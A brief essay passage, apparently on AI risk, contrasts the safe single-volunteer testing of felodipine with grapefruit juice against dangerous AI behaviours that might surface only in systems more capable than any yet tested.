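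Much depends on whether the decisive facts show up in systems whose failures people can survive. In the felodipine case, researchers could measure the drug in one volunteer's blood before giving it with grapefruit juice to anyone else. If a dangerous behaviour appears only in systems more capable than any developers have tested, no debater will know about it until the behaviour appears.
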